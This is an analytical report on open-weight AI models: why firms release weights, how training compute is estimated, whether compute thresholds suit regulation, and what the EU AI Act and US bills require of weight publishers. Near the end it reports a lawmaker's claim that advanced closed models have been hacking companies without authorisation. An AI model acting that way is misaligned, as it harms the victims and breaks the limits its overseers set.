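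Moonshot also earns money directly, since customers who want the original developer's service still pay for it. In the spring, its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue above $200 million. But Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic make from AI.

For a cloud company, a free model can be advertising. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as an "ecosystem and infrastructure strategy". Developers who build on Qwen need somewhere to run their products, and Alibaba rents out computers. Developers had posted more than 113,000 modified versions of Qwen on sites such as Hugging Face by the time DIGITIMES reported on Alibaba's change of strategy. Many of them surely never paid Alibaba anything, since they can run the models on any cloud. But a cloud business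 can justify the expense even if only some of them become customers, unlike a company that sells only its model.

Chip makers benefit in much the same way, because people who download a model need hardware to run it. AMD published instructions for running K3 on its chips the day the weights came out. This made K3 more useful, but AMD doesn't appear to have helped pay for its training. Chip makers keep open models going only if they train some themselves or pay others to.

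Governments have offered more encouragement than money. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026) reports that Chinese officials have adopted "open source" as a slogan, even for the country's approach to development. The state has invested hundreds of billions in chip hardware, according to the article, but has only begun to support AI developers. In the United States, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in August that presented American open models as the answer to Chinese ones. He urged Washington to remove obstacles, including disadvantages over training data, according to *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in this, since looser rules on data would reduce Meta's costs whether or not it released its models.

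### Why some companies stop, and start again

In the spring of 2026 Chinese companies seemed to be giving up on open flagship models. Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's explanation was that the companies needed money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. ChinaTalk expected smaller open models to continue because they help Chinese companies find customers abroad, but said these models would not fund giant data centres.

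The retreat lasted about four months. On 13 August Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It was the first model the company had opened from Max, its top tier, according to Lv (2026) in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro on the same day, and Moonshot had published K3 a little over two weeks earlier. A likely reason for the reversal, given in ChinaTalk's article, is that an open model attracts attention more easily than a closed one that nobody wants to pay for. After K3, a closed Chinese model of similar quality would have been hard to sell.

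That reasoning works best for companies that are behind, and a company's position can change. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success led it to publish ERNIE 4.5, but it kept ERNIE 5.0 closed. If a Chinese developer took a clear lead over the others, it would have more to gain by charging for access.

Meta has changed direction more than once. It began releasing the Llama models in February 2023, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg wrote an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which took nine months to build, as a closed model, but said it hoped to open later versions (Quartz, 2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under a standard permissive licence. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

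Meta kept the promise once it had a better model to sell. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, a closed family of models that it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Three days later it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks this is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and ranks it above GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and K3. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

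Releasing the previous model makes good business sense. Meta had already paid to train Muse Spark, and it gave up little revenue by releasing it because customers who wanted Meta's best model would now choose Muse Wonder. In return, Meta gained users and a stronger political argument. Lambert observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and quality, so even a model some way behind K3 can attract many users. But the licence may deter other developers, because it also covers the model's outputs and doesn't make clear whether developers may train on them.

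Based on SpaceXAI's earlier releases, Lv expects the company to do something similar with its closed Grok 4.6. If more companies adopt this practice, they could keep releasing open weights for as long as closed models are profitable, because giving away an older model costs little once a newer one has replaced it. But the open models would always be at least one generation behind. Moonshot and DeepSeek now publish their best models at launch or within weeks. If they began to wait as Meta does, the gap between open and closed models would grow even if nobody stopped publishing.

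## Does training compute pick out the right models to regulate?

Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. Kimi K3 probably took somewhat more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That would put it in the European AI Act's top class, but well below the 10²⁶ threshold that American officials have used in the past. Several other very good open models appear to be below both thresholds.

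### How to estimate training compute

Researchers usually write the rule of thumb for pre-training, six FLOP per token for each active parameter, as

C = 6ND,

where C is compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the network. To make a prediction, a chip multiplies each active weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

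Kimi K2, from July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Its pre-training therefore took

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 13 times as much as K2. That implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, nearly the same amount of text as K2. Llama took more compute because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, whereas K2 uses about 3% of its trillion. The table shows how much text various open-weight models would need to reach each threshold. The figures for K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro use the parameter counts in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

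| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
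| K2-Horizon (largest) | 379 billion | 24 billion | 71 trillion | 710 trillion |

Moonshot AI has not published the number of training tokens or GPU-hours for K3. If it used as much text as it did for K2, pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, and post-training could easily have pushed the total over it. Twice as much text would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken ten times as much text as K2 used, which seems unlikely.

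A second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train the model, which has 33 billion active parameters, for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves 15–35% of that, the range Denain and Wu assumed, the total is between 1.0 and 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double this, but A.X K2 would still be well below 10²⁵ FLOP.

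Outsiders can check the training compute of an open-weight model more easily than that of a closed one, because the published files reveal its parameter count and only the amount of training text stays secret. For many closed models, Epoch has neither number and infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴. This method will tend to overestimate the compute of efficient models, since they score well with less training.

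### What is hard to count

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, doesn't fit the formula neatly. Each token the model writes takes about 2N FLOP, and each token it learns from takes another 6N. If K3 wrote 10 trillion tokens during this stage and learned from all of them, that added 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as pre-training on K2's text. Developers also discard many attempts, and whether those count can matter a good deal for a model near a threshold.

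Synthetic data raises the different problem of whether to count the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, generates a trillion tokens for a smaller student. Generating the tokens takes only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but if the student's developer must also count the teacher's training, even a tiny student is above the European threshold. Leaving out the teacher's training measures the developer's own effort, while including it comes closer to measuring what went into the student's abilities.

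Counting the teacher model's training compute would also be hard to enforce, because a developer may not admit to using a teacher. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suggests that K3 owes some of its benchmark scores to distillation from Claude. This is only a suspicion, but if it is right, some of the compute behind K3 was Anthropic's, and inspecting Moonshot's data centres wouldn't reveal it.

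Fine-tuning has the same effect. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own model, Composer 2, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A company that starts from published weights may add very little compute, though the result depends on all the compute that went into the original. Epoch AI's projections count a base model and its descendants as one model, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. That is sensible for statistics, but a legislator also has to decide who is responsible when several companies in turn each add a little compute.

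*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to get frontier abilities while staying under a training compute threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use more compute when running the model. Published weights let companies that have never pre-trained a model use the first three methods.

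### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 might belong on it. Only a few of the 33 are open-weight, including Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, and none come from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The researchers first estimated the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and counted the models above the threshold. The results depend heavily on how much companies invest and how many of them keep up with the leader.

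| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely cited or set a record, so the real totals could be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

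Recent evidence suggests that the median projection for 10²⁶ was too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a new disclosure from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably less. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest, such as Fable, could still be above that figure. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is 24 times its estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, whereas fivefold annual growth would have produced a 125-fold increase in three years. Companies keep many figures secret, so larger runs may well exist.

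Even so, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. A developer that now trains its models with 10²⁴ FLOP will reach 10²⁵ in about 17 months if its compute grows 5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the frontier. At 2.5-fold a year, it will take two and a half years. If its budget doesn't grow, cheaper chips alone will get it there in just under six years.

### The case for counting compute

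Supporters of compute thresholds have mostly practical reasons. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarises them by calling compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of power, and governments can restrict who gets the chips. Lawmakers can also set a threshold in FLOP, whereas they have no comparable way to count how dangerous a model is.

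Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators can also measure compute before a model's release, and that a compute threshold spares small developers. Measuring it before release is especially important for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act expects developers to know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold, since they have to reserve chips before they start training. A.X K2's developers, for example, calculated their total FLOP from the planned number of chips and days, then chose a model design to fit.

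Thresholds spare small developers, at least for now. On the assumptions used earlier for K2-Horizon, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $12 million to $56 million, more than nearly any university can afford. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10²⁷. Anthropic's disclosure and Epoch's figure for Grok 4 suggest that the gap is usually smaller. But Sacks is right that the burden will reach smaller companies, because the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP halves about every 21 months as chips improve.

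Regulators could raise the threshold as costs fall. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, even though European governments had asked for one and tens of models were about to exceed the existing threshold.

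Compute is easier to define than to verify. Ansari found that the European and American rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies already record chips and hours for billing, but those records don't cover a company's own machines. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who are trying to hide their work. Chips that reliably count their own FLOP for regulators would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to come into wide use.

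### Where compute misleads

According to Ansari, Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not consistently mean more risk. Compute thresholds assume a stable relation in which risk rises with compute.

The record of open models supports Hooker's argument. R1 is a capable model but took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the European threshold would not have covered it on compute alone. Kimi K2 and the largest K2-Horizon model also fall below it. The threshold does cover Inflection-2, a 2023 model that took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than nine times as much compute as R1.

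K3 is a harder case for the critics, because it is among the most capable models and its training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that it scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only three models did better, including Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9; Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.7. The existing European threshold therefore probably works for K3. The higher threshold that Erben and colleagues proposed would probably miss it, along with most of the Claude models of 2026.

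Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models. But if the aim is to cover every model that can do a certain kind of harm, the threshold has to fall, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. By that figure, 10²⁵ FLOP spent on K3 achieved as much as 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, and a threshold meant to cover the same ability would have had to drop by 60% in that year. No single threshold can serve both aims, and much of the argument over where to set it is about which aim to prefer.

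Chip shortages make the problem worse, because export controls that limit a developer's chips give it a strong reason to learn how to build capable models below a compute threshold. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, Fortune reported.

Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use the model. A user can let it reason for longer, run it many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to software tools. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra compute per question. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction surely varies by task. But anyone who downloads the weights can decide how much extra compute to use, and the developer can't limit it.

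*The Closing Window* (2026) states that a training threshold protects people only if models below it are not dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that this condition already fails for some kinds of harm, because current limits leave people with enough compute for several kinds of harmful campaign. It also measures the compute required for ordinary work, including spam filtering, call-centre transcription and protein structure prediction, and concludes that limits low enough to stop these campaigns would seriously disrupt such work.

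### Cost, size and tested ability

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) mentions other measures legislators could use, such as benchmark results, revenue, users, types of use and the number of parameters. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but the count is a poor guide to training compute. Llama 3.1 405B and the largest K2-Horizon model are almost the same size, but Llama took about 18 times as much compute to train.

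*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that some laws and proposals have set thresholds by development cost. Cost is a better guide than compute to whether a company can afford to comply, but a worse guide to the model itself, because the same 10²⁵ FLOP can cost one developer almost five times as much as another, depending on their chips and how well they use them. A law based on cost would also have to define which expenses count as development. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered only one training run, and a company trying to stay under a limit would prefer to count costs that way.

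A test of company size protects universities and start-ups more reliably than a FLOP threshold, which can come to cover them as chips get cheaper. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a California bill they support, which combines the two tests. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, including staff pay. Z.ai might well escape such a rule. Its research computing cost $216 million in the year that Denain and Wu studied, yet its GLM-5.3 is about as good at building complete cyberattacks as a model Anthropic had restricted because of that ability.

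Revenue and user numbers can understate the influence of a company that releases open-weight models. When other companies host a model, they collect much of the revenue, and the developer cannot count people who run it on their own machines. A small company can therefore have a very large effect that doesn't show in its accounts.

Tested ability comes closest to what legislators care about. If they are worried about hacking, they can have someone test how well the model hacks. But the developer has to train the model first, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model may do better with more attempts, better tools or a little fine-tuning, all of which are available to anyone who downloads it. Testers of an open model should therefore try these things before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

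Compute can help decide which models to test. Ansari recommends using thresholds this way, as a first screen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and says that governments should be ready to change both the cutoff and the metric. For open models, the threshold would have to be lower than the current ones. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered R1, Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon, but it would also cover training runs costing as little as $1.2 million, some of them at universities. That would be tolerable only if the first test were cheap, which it could be. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, though somebody has to pay for building the network and interpreting the result.

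## What do laws with compute thresholds require of those who publish weights?

No law with a compute threshold currently forbids publishing weights. The European AI Act partly exempts small open models, but at 10²⁵ FLOP it withdraws the exemption and adds duties that are hard to meet once other people have copies. American state laws apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, which few open-weight models, if any, have reached. Two bills in Congress would go further, and one would let the government suspend a model and any models derived from it.

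### The European thresholds

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the European Union under their own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and posting the model for download counts as offering it. In its guidance on the Act, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The definition may still exclude a narrow model above that figure or include a versatile one below it.

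The Commission says 10²³ FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, that implies about 17 trillion training tokens. On the cost assumptions used earlier, such a run costs between $120,000 and $560,000, so the basic rules cover many models made by universities and small companies. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
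- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore carries systemic risk. The provider of such a model has further duties, whether or not the weights are public.

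### What the open-source exemption covers

Providers of open models do not have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a European representative if they use a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, and do not make money from the model. The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk class.

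The rule against making money still allows some sales. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a blog post by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that a provider breaks the rule by offering the model under two licences, one of them commercial, or by demanding users' data in return for access. A provider may sell optional support, or a premium version with extra tools, as long as the free model stays fully usable. A cloud company can therefore publish a small model to attract customers and remain exempt.

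A licence like Kimi K3's would probably fail the test, because it requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. K3 was probably trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would rule out an exemption under any licence, but a smaller developer that copied K3's licence could lose the exemption.

The Act's exemption requires less than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Developers do not have to release training code to qualify, so an open-weight model with a permissive licence can be exempt without meeting that definition.

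Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Both concern training data, the part of their work that developers are least willing to discuss. A summary reveals far less than the data would, but a company that trained on text of doubtful legality can't escape these obligations by releasing its model for free.

These details come from Commission guidelines, which are not legally binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

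### Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training begins.

Providers can estimate compute from hardware records or from the model's design, and WilmerHale reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. That is a wide margin for a model near the threshold. It allows any figure from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when applied to the lower estimate for K3's pre-training, which is just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

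In the notice, the provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from the day the model reaches the threshold, and if the Commission accepts the argument, they end on the day it tells the provider. A developer that publishes weights while it waits for the answer therefore takes a risk, because the duties will continue if the Commission disagrees.

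This argument should get easier to make as a model ages, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but now far from the frontier. Moonshot could hardly make the same argument for K3.

The Commission can also put a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. DeepSeek's R1 would have been an obvious candidate when it came out. This power makes up for some weaknesses of compute as a measure of risk, but it also means an efficient open developer can't be sure that staying below the threshold will preserve its exemption.

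### Duties that are hard to meet after release

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. An open developer can do this as well as any other if it tests before release and includes in its tests versions that outsiders might produce by fine-tuning.

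Reducing the risks is harder, because the duty extends to risks from the model's use, which an open developer can't control. The developer has to act before release, for example by leaving hacking material out of the training data. If that doesn't work, the only reliable measure left is to withhold the weights.

A developer can only report incidents it knows about, and one that publishes its weights may first learn of an incident from a journalist or a hosting company. It must also report possible corrective measures, though it can't impose them on copies already downloaded.

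The security duty makes sense only before publication. If someone steals the weights during testing, the developer loses the chance to fix what the tests find before the model is released. After publication, anyone can download the weights, so there is no reason to guard them against theft.

Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by convincing the Commission that another approach is adequate. An open developer could argue that unusually thorough testing before release makes up for its lack of control afterwards. The developer would be wise to make this case before release, because it can't withdraw the weights if the Commission is unconvinced.

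### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most people who fine-tune a published model take on none of these duties. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. They then have to document only the changes and the new training data, since the original provider is responsible for the rest.

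If the original model's compute is unknown, the modifier uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The table applies this rule to two well-known models and to models whose compute is secret, with costs based on the same assumptions as before.

| Original model | Original compute | Modifier becomes a provider above | Cost of that much compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $15 million to $71 million |
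| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.2 million to $5.6 million |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4 million to $19 million |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | $40,000 to $190,000 |

Very few companies will spend millions of dollars modifying someone else's model, so the limit is high enough for most documented models. The limit in the last row, for models whose training compute is unknown, is easier to exceed. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes the weights but not the compute. A start-up that knew the true figure could use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on fine-tuning before it became a provider. Without that figure, its limit is about 90 times lower, and a serious fine-tuning project could make it a provider.

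The rule also leaves a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one company adds 1.9 × 10²⁴ and a second adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The final model has used 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but each company added less than a third of the compute behind the model it started from, so on a literal reading neither becomes a provider. The Commission would have to designate the model for the stricter duties to apply.

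### European enforcement so far

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fully enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before the rules took effect, such as Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For companies with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies.

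*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has begun enforcement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how these affected Europe and what they changed afterwards. An open letter from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urges European leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute.

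Both companies earn their money from closed models, so these requests are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a developer of open weights. Moonshot would be much harder to regulate. If training K3 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company needs a European representative, whom the Commission could contact. But the Commission would have less leverage over a company with few European customers, and removing K3 from the market would not remove the copies Europeans have already downloaded.

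### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, describing its intended uses and any restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

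Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue test. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

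Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies independent audits as the main difference from the California and New York laws. Large developers will need an audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights requires the same report as launching a paid service. Open developers can still comply fairly easily, because the law mostly requires companies to describe their precautions and follow them. The security part of the framework applies only to unreleased weights, which avoids the difficulty that the European duty creates. Incident reporting is harder because a developer has to find out what happened on other people's computers.

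Most open models also fall below the compute threshold. K3 is probably well below it, and Meta's Muse Spark Open would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it. Meta easily meets the revenue test, but its framework has to cover only models above the compute threshold. For now, these laws give anyone publishing weights very little reason to stop.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace much of this state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, then adds duties in tiers based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, and its sponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan.

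| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | A public report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Assessment by a licensed outside body at least every six months |

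Each violation of these duties could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The spending test keeps developers with low costs out of the large tier. At its recent rate, Z.ai would spend about $650 million on research computing in three years, so it might stay out of that tier even if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Staff pay and other development costs could still put it in the large tier.

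Under the bill, as in California, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment. If a company sells access to a closed model and later publishes its weights, the release can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new public report, including any assessment of catastrophic risk. That would apply to Meta's practice of opening a model once it has a better one to sell, if the released model were above the threshold.

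The bill could also cause trouble for licences that restrict what users may change, because it counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. If a licence forbids removing the model's refusals and someone removes them anyway, then on a literal reading the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning about it, even though anyone with the weights can remove them.

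The bill has no counterpart to Europe's one-third rule. It counts the compute of the original run together with later modifications that "the developer" makes, but does not make clear what a second company that fine-tunes a published model must count. Counting only the second company's own compute would exempt practically everyone who fine-tunes, while including the original run would make a hobbyist who fine-tunes a large enough model a frontier developer. The first reading is more sensible, but people who build on open weights would surely want Congress to state this explicitly.

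A new Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. This would protect small developers as chips get cheaper. But if developers keep getting more capable models from the same compute, only Congress could lower the thresholds to match.

### Emergency orders and copied weights

The FRONTIER Act's most forceful provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For example, the model might provide help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

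The Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could then request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

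Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers any version made by changing the weights, including by fine-tuning, compressing or merging them. It extends to models developed later that learn in substantial part from the suspended model's outputs. An order could therefore cover a distilled model even if training it took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud company with a hosting agreement like the one Moonshot requires for K3 might well be bound. A university that downloaded the weights a month before the order and has no dealings with the developer probably wouldn't be, so it could apparently keep using its copy even though the order covers that model. The government could stop official distribution with an order, but it would need some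 other legal power to restrict independent users.

The provision also protects developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer impose new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. That clause targets laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

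### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI services to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and its operator offers it through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

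Under the earlier cost assumptions, $100 million buys between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, somewhat less than the state thresholds. That amount will grow as computing gets cheaper, so the test partly adjusts itself. The outcome for a model could depend on whether officials count failed experiments as part of its development. K3's final training run probably cost less than $100 million, but all the computing behind it may have cost more.

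The bill would not cover a company that only publishes weights, because it doesn't run a service. It would cover a cloud company that earned enough from hosting someone else's expensive open model, though that company could comply by switching off its own copy. The bill also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use.

This focus on services fits the sponsors' concerns. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the California Democrat cites advanced closed-weight models that have been hacking other companies without authorisation. But the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available. If it extended the shutdown duty to publishers of weights, they could not comply, and the rule would amount to a ban on publishing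 large models commercially.

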